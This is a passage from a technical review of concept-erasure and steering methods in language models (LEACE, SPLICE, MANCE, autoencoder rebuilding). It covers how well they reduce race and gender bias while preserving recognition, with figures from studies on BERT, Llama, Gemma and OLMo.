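Overlap between directions is easiest to study in balanced data, where every profession has the same share of women and the statistical limit disappears. If the cosine between the gender and profession directions is 0.6, simple projection reduces the profession reading to 64% of its original value, as before. LEACE can subtract exactly what gender contributed and leave the profession signal intact, provided the activations contain no noise. With noise, some of the profession signal is lost because part of it lay along the dimension that LEACE removed. A better method can therefore avoid much of the harm from overlap, but no method can avoid the limit set by correlated labels.

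Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, trained BERT to distinguish professors from people in other professions, using sets of biographies in which gender was correlated with profession to different degrees. In the most extreme set, 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the others were women. LEACE left only 7% of the squared distance between the average activations of professors and others, and a simpler projection along the difference between the gender averages left 0.1%.

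The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much of this loss comes from the correlation between the gender and profession labels. If the two directions were perpendicular and equally strong, with no noise, that correlation alone would leave about 8% after LEACE and 5% after the simpler projection. The LEACE result is close to this estimate, but the simpler projection removed far more than the correlation explains. BERT probably added further overlap between gender and profession, perhaps because it learned during training to use gender as a clue to profession.

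Gender and profession are less strongly correlated in the full collection, which covers all 28 professions. When the researchers kept the original classifier, its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1% after LEACE and to 78.4% after the simpler projection. When they retrained it, the two methods did about equally well. Most of the accuracy loss here came from the choice of projection and from not retraining the classifier.

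Erasing a concept that a model needs for everything it writes does far more harm. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a simpler method. Removing the same number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69. Because the damage differs so much between methods, the damage from a single method is not a reliable measure of how entangled a concept is.

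### Protecting a chosen task

If a developer knows which information to keep, the erasure method can protect it. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, makes the average activations of women and men equal while leaving the difference between the professions' average activations unchanged.

In the worked example, SPLICE divides LEACE's profession readings by 0.64, which restores the average difference between nurses and surgeons to 2. But female nurses now have a reading of 0.625 and male nurses 2.5, so the gender difference within each profession has grown from 1.2 to almost 1.9. The random variation grows by the same factor, so a classifier with its threshold at zero makes exactly as many mistakes as after LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that SPLICE, LEACE and the simpler projection all lead to the same predictions if a developer retrains an ordinary linear classifier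 without penalising large weights.

SPLICE can help when the rest of the model stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested how strongly Llama 2 7B relied on stereotypical clues, from words such as "plumber", and factual clues, from words such as "waitress", when choosing between "he" and "she". In the original model, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6, and the same increase in its factual score multiplied them by 15.7. All the methods reduced the stereotype figure to between 0.8 and 0.9. The factual figure fell to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE.

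The increase to 24.3 shows that the model's behaviour can change even when the average differences stay fixed. When the researchers applied SPLICE to the last nine layers, the factual figure reached 78. They also tested how accurately the model identified which profession a pronoun referred to, and accuracy fell as they applied SPLICE to more layers. They acknowledge that protecting the task can distort the activations in other ways.

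He and colleagues protect the task differently, by erasing only the differences within each group. In the worked example, they would remove the gender difference among nurses and among surgeons. This removes the first number and leaves the profession reading at 1 or −1, so profession is fully preserved, but anyone can still guess gender from profession with 80% accuracy. On the chest X-rays, the linear classifier scored 87% with this approach, compared with 73% after LEACE. Chest tubes were easier to detect overall than after LEACE, but about equally detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

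The approach therefore hides the concept less completely, and it requires labels for both the task and the concept, with enough examples of every combination. It is reasonable when the task is legitimate and the only concern is information about gender in the activations beyond what the task label already implies. It would not suit a developer who wants gender to be impossible to guess.

### Nonlinear erasure

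Groups with the same average can still differ in other ways. If a reading is always 0 for women and 1 or −1 equally often for men, both averages are 0, but a nonlinear probe can tell the groups apart perfectly.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tried to remove such differences. Their method trains a small neural network to recognise the concept and uses it to find how each activation would have to change to make recognition harder. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which similar, unedited activations also vary, so that the activations stay realistic and retain their other information. Each of the 60 steps moves an activation by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes two further directions along which the groups differ in how much they vary.

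The researchers tested 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired one of 13 language models with one of three concepts to erase: gender, flattery of the user, and the safety of an answer. The other 80 came from photographs of faces, with 40 attributes to erase and two sets of other attributes to preserve for each. They compared the methods under four limits, which allowed accuracy on the preserved labels to fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points.

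With a budget of three points, MANCE++ reduced a new nonlinear probe to chance on average across the 39 language settings and stayed within the budget in 37 of them. LEACE left the probe almost 19 points above chance. A version of MANCE++ that could change activations in any direction left it about 10 points above chance and stayed within the budget in only 30 settings.

Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove, with profession as the information to preserve. MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to chance in 3 of the 13 models with a budget of one point, and in 12 with a budget of five. Every model processed the same biographies, so the correlation between the gender and profession labels can't explain why some models needed a larger budget than others. The models may differ in how much they entangle gender with profession, but some of the difference may also be random variation,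 since one point is only 24 of the 2,400 test biographies.

For the photographs, Avitan and colleagues used the correlation between labels as a proxy for entanglement. When they erased whether a person was male, for example, one of the attributes they aimed to preserve was wearing lipstick, which had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with gender. MANCE++ met the one-point budget for 39 of the 40 attributes when the preserved labels were the least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

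This does not show that overlapping directions caused the damage. Label correlation depends only on the photographs, so it would be the same for any model, even one that stored all attributes at right angles. The statistical limit alone would make correlated attributes harder to preserve. A better test would keep the labels fixed, measure the overlap in several models, and check whether the overlap predicts the remaining damage.

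### Rebuilding activations without gender

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each activation into a code of 512 numbers and another to rebuild the activation from the code and a separate gender label. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and any statistical dependence between the code and gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, it can rebuild the activation from a code that omits gender.

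On BERT's activations for biographies, this method reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to about 56%, close to chance, while accuracy on profession was about 74%. Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, kept only 56% to 61% accuracy on profession at a similar level of erasure.

Simai and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their method keeps everything except the erased concept. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of that concept, but profession and gender are correlated. To see what happens when this assumption fails, they generated artificial data in which one of three quantities was correlated with the concept. As the correlation increased, the method gradually lost that quantity but kept the other two almost perfectly, as the statistical limit predicts.

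The same networks can also change a concept by rebuilding an activation with a different label. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers replaced the activation just before the model's output with one rebuilt for the other gender. A new probe's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 63.3% on the person's original gender and from 56.2% to 49.5% on profession. Three simpler methods preserved profession better, with probe accuracy of 54% to 56%, but made the original gender easier to recover, with accuracy of 89% to 99%.

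Some of the 6.7-point loss on profession probably comes from imperfect rebuilding of the activations rather than from the entanglement of gender and profession. A related test on toxicity separates the two effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the topic of a text fell from 52.0% to 49.1% when the networks rebuilt the activations without changing toxicity, and to 44.8% when they changed it from toxic to non-toxic. About two-fifths of the loss therefore came from rebuilding alone. Correlation may explain much of the rest, because topic alone predicted toxicity in these texts with 71.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Removing every trace of toxicity would therefore also remove some information about the topic.

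### What this implies for rare concepts

None of these experiments varied how often the erased concept appeared in the language model's training data, so they don't test whether rarer concepts are more entangled. But the arithmetic of correlated labels suggests how erasing a rare concept might cause different damage than erasing a common one.

Suppose 1% of texts are abusive, all abusive texts are negative in tone, and half of all texts are negative. The correlation between abuse and negativity is then 0.1. In the idealised model of the worked example, erasing abuse would shrink the average difference between negative and other texts by only 1%, because few negative texts are abusive.

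The average change is small, but the change for abusive texts is large. If negative texts have a reading of 1 and others 0, erasure lowers the reading for abusive texts from 1 to about 0.5, the average for all texts. By this measure, they would no longer appear more negative than a typical text. A test on ordinary text would barely detect this loss, but a model that has to recognise abuse would need the lost information.

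## Race and gender: reducing bias while keeping recognition

A developer who erases gender from a model's activations may remove information the model needs. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States has historically applied only to men, and a model that can't distinguish men from women will get questions about it wrong. The practical question is whether a developer can stop a model from stereotyping by race or gender while keeping its ability to recognise when race or gender matters. If stereotyping and recognition depend on overlapping directions, the second link predicts that suppressing one will damage the other.

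Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a benchmark of 16,000 questions to test whether models know when to treat groups differently. Some questions concern facts, such as who is subject to the draft, and others concern values, such as whether calling someone a terrorist does more harm if that person is Muslim. Their results for ten models suggest that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at such questions.

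### Names, professions and education

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested recognition and stereotyping in the same model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, using five tasks. In two tasks, the model labelled 400 first names by race or by gender, and the researchers checked its answers against known labels. In two others, it assigned a race or a gender to 41 professions, such as nurse and engineer, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. In the fifth, it assigned each profession an education level, which is partly a matter of fact. Each prompt listed eight names or professions and asked the model to write a label after each one.

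For professions, they measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution:

bias = Σ P(c) log₂(P(c) / R(c))

Here P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is the share in the reference. For race and gender, every label has an equal share in the reference. For education, the reference shares come from US labour statistics. If every answer about nurses is labelled female, the bias for nurses is 1, and if half are labelled male, it is 0. With four racial labels, the maximum is 2.

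The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find directions to switch off, selecting them by two methods. Attribution estimates how much each direction raises the probability of the answer the model is about to give, while correlation selects directions that tend to be active when a particular label applies. They set the top 100 directions in each layer to zero at the name or profession. They also tried switching off only the directions that both methods selected.

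The table shows the main results. The first column gives the task that the researchers used to find the directions.

| Directions switched off | Method | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (race) | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of names | Both | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
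| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| None (gender) | – | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

The best result for gender reduced bias by 6.1% with no loss of accuracy on names. The best result for race reduced bias by 34.2% but lowered accuracy by 2.1%. The results for race were also much more sensitive to the choice of directions. One choice lowered accuracy by 14.5% and increased bias by 11.1%, and another nearly doubled the bias.

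Shan and Mueller conclude that gender bias is fairly separate from the model's core abilities, including gender recognition, while race bias is deeply entangled with recognising race. "Entangled" here describes the effects of their interventions, because they did not measure angles between directions.

The numbers only partly support this contrast. Gender recognition may have survived because the intervention changed so little. Average gender bias fell by 0.042 across the 41 professions, and three of them (cook, CEO and supervisor) account for nearly all of that drop. The intervention on race had much larger effects, lowering bias by more than 1 for sheriffs, engineers and cashiers but raising it by about 0.3 for janitors and carpenters.

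The gender intervention also had a side effect that accuracy on names doesn't measure. The researchers calculated the perplexity of the model's lists, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. Switching off the attributed directions for the gender of professions raised perplexity by 70.5%, whereas the best intervention on race raised it by only 3.4%. The lists follow a rigid format, so the increase may mostly reflect stray punctuation and irregular spacing.

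A more natural test gave better results for gender. The model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in 240 sentences where the pronoun conflicted with the stereotype for an occupation. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with the attribution method. But every other way of choosing directions raised accuracy to at least 78%, including ways that hadn't reduced bias on professions. Switching off randomly chosen directions would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right ones.

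The favourable result for race did not hold when the model had to write the label before the name or profession. Every intervention on race then lowered accuracy and increased bias. Gender bias still tended to fall, but accuracy on names fell too. In this format, the researchers changed the activations at the label, such as "Asian", so they may have interfered directly with the meaning of the word.

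A method that suits one concept can fail on another, as the results for education show. Switching off the attributed directions increased education bias by 75.5%, because the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for most professions. It had assigned counsellors a master's degree 75% of the time, but afterwards it assigned them a bachelor's degree 86% of the time. The correlation method reduced education bias by 30.7% but made the model's answers for lawyers less realistic. The model had always given lawyers a doctoral-level degree, which is close to the truth in the United States, where the statistics count a law degree as doctoral-level. After the intervention, it did so only 43% of the time.

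The same education interventions also changed gender and race bias. Attribution reduced each by nearly 10%, while correlation reduced gender bias by 4% and increased race bias by 3%. A developer who measured only education bias would have missed these changes.

### When a model stops reading "black" as a race

Weakening a model's recognition of race can also increase its bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They wrote 9,232 prompts about "black" and "white". The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to a word such as "revolver". The implicit prompts didn't mention race and asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

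Alignment training had opposite effects on the two tests. In the 70-billion-parameter model, biased answers to explicit prompts fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

This is probably because the aligned model read the words as colours. When the researchers made clear that the prompt was about colours, implicit bias was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the bias dropped to 38.5%.

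Sun and colleagues looked for this reading inside the model using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Their score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". In the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.188 for the ambiguous prompts and 0.189 for prompts that were clearly about colour. Names gave −0.345, so the model could still represent race when the context made it plain. In the model without alignment training, the score for ambiguous prompts was close to zero.

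Restoring the racial reading of "black" and "white" reduced the bias. The researchers took activations for the two words from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. Bias in the aligned 8-billion-parameter model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations in early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races reduced implicit bias further, to 42.4%. When fine-tuning changed only the early layers, implicit bias fell to 42.3%, and biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. The main side effect was that the model more often made a positive statement without answering the question. It did this in 0.7% of responses before fine-tuning, 3.7% after changes to the early layers, and about 17% after changes to the late layers or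 all layers.

Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race activates what the model learned in alignment training about avoiding racial bias. If so, a developer who suppressed the model's representation of race could make its stereotypes worse. The fine-tuning is weaker evidence for this than the inserted activations, because some of its examples also described racial disparities and so taught the model more than the meaning of two words. It is also debatable whether pairing the colour black with guilt is racial bias. The researchers count it as bias because a reader could reasonably take it that way.

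Other work also suggests that models can recognise race without using that information. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions such as which group's representation among university teachers to increase, Black or White Americans. The benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct because they are underrepresented in that job, though people disagree about such policies. Of five methods, asking a model to decide whether group differences matter before answering scored best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

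The researchers also found neurons associated with recognising relevant differences. Switching these off lowered performance by about 17% on questions where differences matter, much more than switching off the same number of random neurons. The models therefore had this ability but often didn't use it when asked in the usual way.

### Hiring decisions

Hiring is a more favourable case because developers usually want race and gender to have no effect on the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the same résumés with different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview each candidate. In simple prompts, an instruction to avoid discrimination prevented measurable bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to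 12 percentage points. These differences consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, although the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers to prompts with and without information about race or gender. Telling the model to ignore this information mostly reduced the gap between groups, but moved its answers further from those it gave when the prompt left it out. In some cases, the model became biased against a group it had previously favoured.

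Karvonen and Marks instead edited the activations of four open models. For both race and gender, they computed the difference between group means on an artificial dataset and divided each entry by its standard deviation, a simple form of whitening. They then applied projection at every token in every layer, setting the reading to the midpoint between the two groups' averages instead of to zero.

Bias fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and was typically under 1. The edit also worked when the only clue was a college affiliation, such as membership in a historically Black university's alumni network, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. The overlap between different signs of race was useful because a developer would struggle to list every clue.

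Setting the readings to the midpoint lowered accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting them to zero instead severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, which means much of the potential harm came from the choice of target value.

In a realistic hiring prompt, the edit also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. It probably made the model more lenient in general as well as less biased, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would raise the average by only 6 points. Even with a second gap for gender, removing bias is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

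The experiment shows that a developer can make a model's hiring decisions much fairer with modest side effects, but it doesn't establish that the model can still recognize race and gender. The researchers point out that the edit may leave much of what the model knows about them intact. However, they tested only hiring decisions and general knowledge, not whether the edited models could still answer questions in which race or gender matters.

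### Steering towards African American English

Reducing bias against a dialect requires a model to recognise the dialect and respond to it appropriately. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets, each paired with a version in Standard American English. The researchers gave six models the beginning of a tweet and asked them to choose between continuations in the two dialects. Most of the models preferred Standard American English even when the beginning was in African American English.

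To change this, the researchers steered the models along the difference of means between the original tweets and their Standard English versions, at the four layers that appeared to influence the choice most. The models then chose a matching continuation for 50% to 66% of African American English openings, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points, but a substantial bias remained.

Most of the side effects were small. The models chose matching continuations for Standard English almost as often as before, with changes of at most three points, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. The perplexity of Standard English text rose by less than 5% in five models, but by 19.4% in Phi-3. In a blind comparison, three native speakers on the research team judged the steered text the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%.

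This is a useful test of the claim about rare concepts, because African American English was very rare in the filtered web corpus that Dodge and colleagues examined. If rare concepts were always hard to control, steering along this direction should have done more damage. But we don't know how common the dialect was in these six models' training data, and the researchers didn't measure its overlap with other concepts. They were also strengthening a rare concept, whereas the claim is about suppressing one.

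### Why race might be harder than gender

A second comparison also found gender easier to control than race. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had OLMo-7B-Instruct write descriptions of imaginary patients. For multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women. The researchers took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied it into one middle layer, at the position of the disease's name. When they doubled its strength, the model described every patient as a man. The same method changed a patient's race less reliably, but worked better when they altered several neighbouring layers at once.

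In a related test, about 95% of the model's answers included the intended gender and 78% included the intended race. None included the opposite gender or race, so the rates differ only because the model left out race more often.

Gender is probably more common than race in English text, so the first link could explain the difference between them. But none of these studies counted how often either appears in the training data, and no experiment has yet shown whether frequency is the cause.

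The errors on names are at best indirect evidence. Shan and Mueller found that Gemma-2-9B often misjudged the race of less common Asian names, such as "Blong" and "Avani", but its gender errors also tended to involve less familiar names, such as "Chiharu" and "Barkha". Rarity may therefore make a name harder to classify in general, without making race more entangled than gender.

The smaller Gemma-2-2B identified race correctly for 61.8% of names, compared with 94.9% for the 9B model. The gap was narrower for gender, at 80.8% and 87.3%. The smaller model identified race correctly for 79% of White names but only 58% of Black and Asian names and 52% of Hispanic names. This pattern would fit a model that had learned too little about less common groups. The larger model has more capacity and may also have seen more text, so the comparison can't show whether the smaller model lacked capacity or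 training text.

Poor recognition also can't explain the larger model's difficulties. Gemma-2-9B identified race more accurately than gender, even though it had to choose among four labels for race and only two for gender. Race was still more sensitive than gender to the choice of directions.

Prompt format can affect accuracy more than any plausible difference in how often names appear in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified 88.5% of Black names when it wrote the label after the name, but only 33.3% when it wrote the label first. For White names, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 83.4%. The training data was the same for both formats, so a low score for one group does not necessarily mean the model saw too few examples of that group.

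The number of labels could explain part of the difference between race and gender. If an intervention makes the model less likely to label sheriffs White, the model can switch to any of three other labels, which may create a new stereotype. Gender has only two labels, so a less lopsided answer is always closer to an equal split.

Race may also be a less unified concept than gender. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found that neurons associated with race in three models responded to a mixture of group names, countries, languages, surnames and historical terms. When a clinical note mentioned only a patient's language or country, Llama-3.1-8B misclassified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of neurons tied to explicit racial labels corrected about 80% of these errors, but reversing the effect of neurons tied to countries and languages corrected fewer.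 Other parts of the network may have compensated, because they also carried this information. Gender has more consistent markers, such as pronouns, which may be why a single direction captured it so well in An and colleagues' study of the same model.

Some associations with race are plainly harmful. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found an autoencoder direction in each of two Gemma-2 models that responded to "African American". In clinical notes, these directions also responded to mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment, and conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Strengthening them made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, while strengthening a direction for White patients had little effect.

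Switching the direction off in Gemma-2-2B reduced the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%. A prompt that warned against stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. The method was less successful on realistic tasks that required reasoning about a patient's notes. The researchers did not want to remove race from the model entirely, because some differences between groups matter for diagnosis. A single direction that combines recognition, medical facts and stigma is poorly suited to reducing bias while keeping those differences. However, the autoencoder may have combined them even if the language model stores them separately.

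OLMo would be a good model for testing the effect of frequency, because its training data is public. Researchers could count references to each racial group in that data and compare two groups at a time, so that race had the same number of labels as gender. They could then check whether the groups mentioned less often had more overlapping directions, and whether suppressing a stereotype caused more side effects for them. They would also need to match the groups' names for tokenization and account for the different contexts in which the groups appear.

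If models represent race poorly because they have seen too few examples, training them on more varied text about the less common groups might help. If the difficulty is that many different things indicate race, more text would not remove it, and developers would have to find out which of those associations a particular task depends on.
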